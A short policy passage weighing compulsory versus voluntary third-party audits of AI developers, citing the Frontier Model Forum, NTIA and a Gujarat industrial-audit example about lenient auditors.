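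Critics also worry that compulsory audits will become box-ticking. An auditor worried about liability might check whether a company holds an annual safety meeting, but not whether the meeting led to a good decision. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be audited, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. That is true, but the law could still require outside assessments. NTIA added that audits do not remove the need for regulators to inspect AI systems themselves.

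Supporters of compulsory audits point out that a company can restrict or end a voluntary one. Voluntary audits also tend to miss the companies that most need them, because a careless developer or one with something to hide is less likely to volunteer.

But requiring audits does not ensure that auditors report honestly. Gujarat required audits of many industrial plants, and the reports were nearly worthless until the state changed how auditors were chosen and paid and how their work was checked. A law that requires an annual audit but lets the company pick a lenient auditor could leave the public worse informed than no audit would, because people would rely on the certificate.
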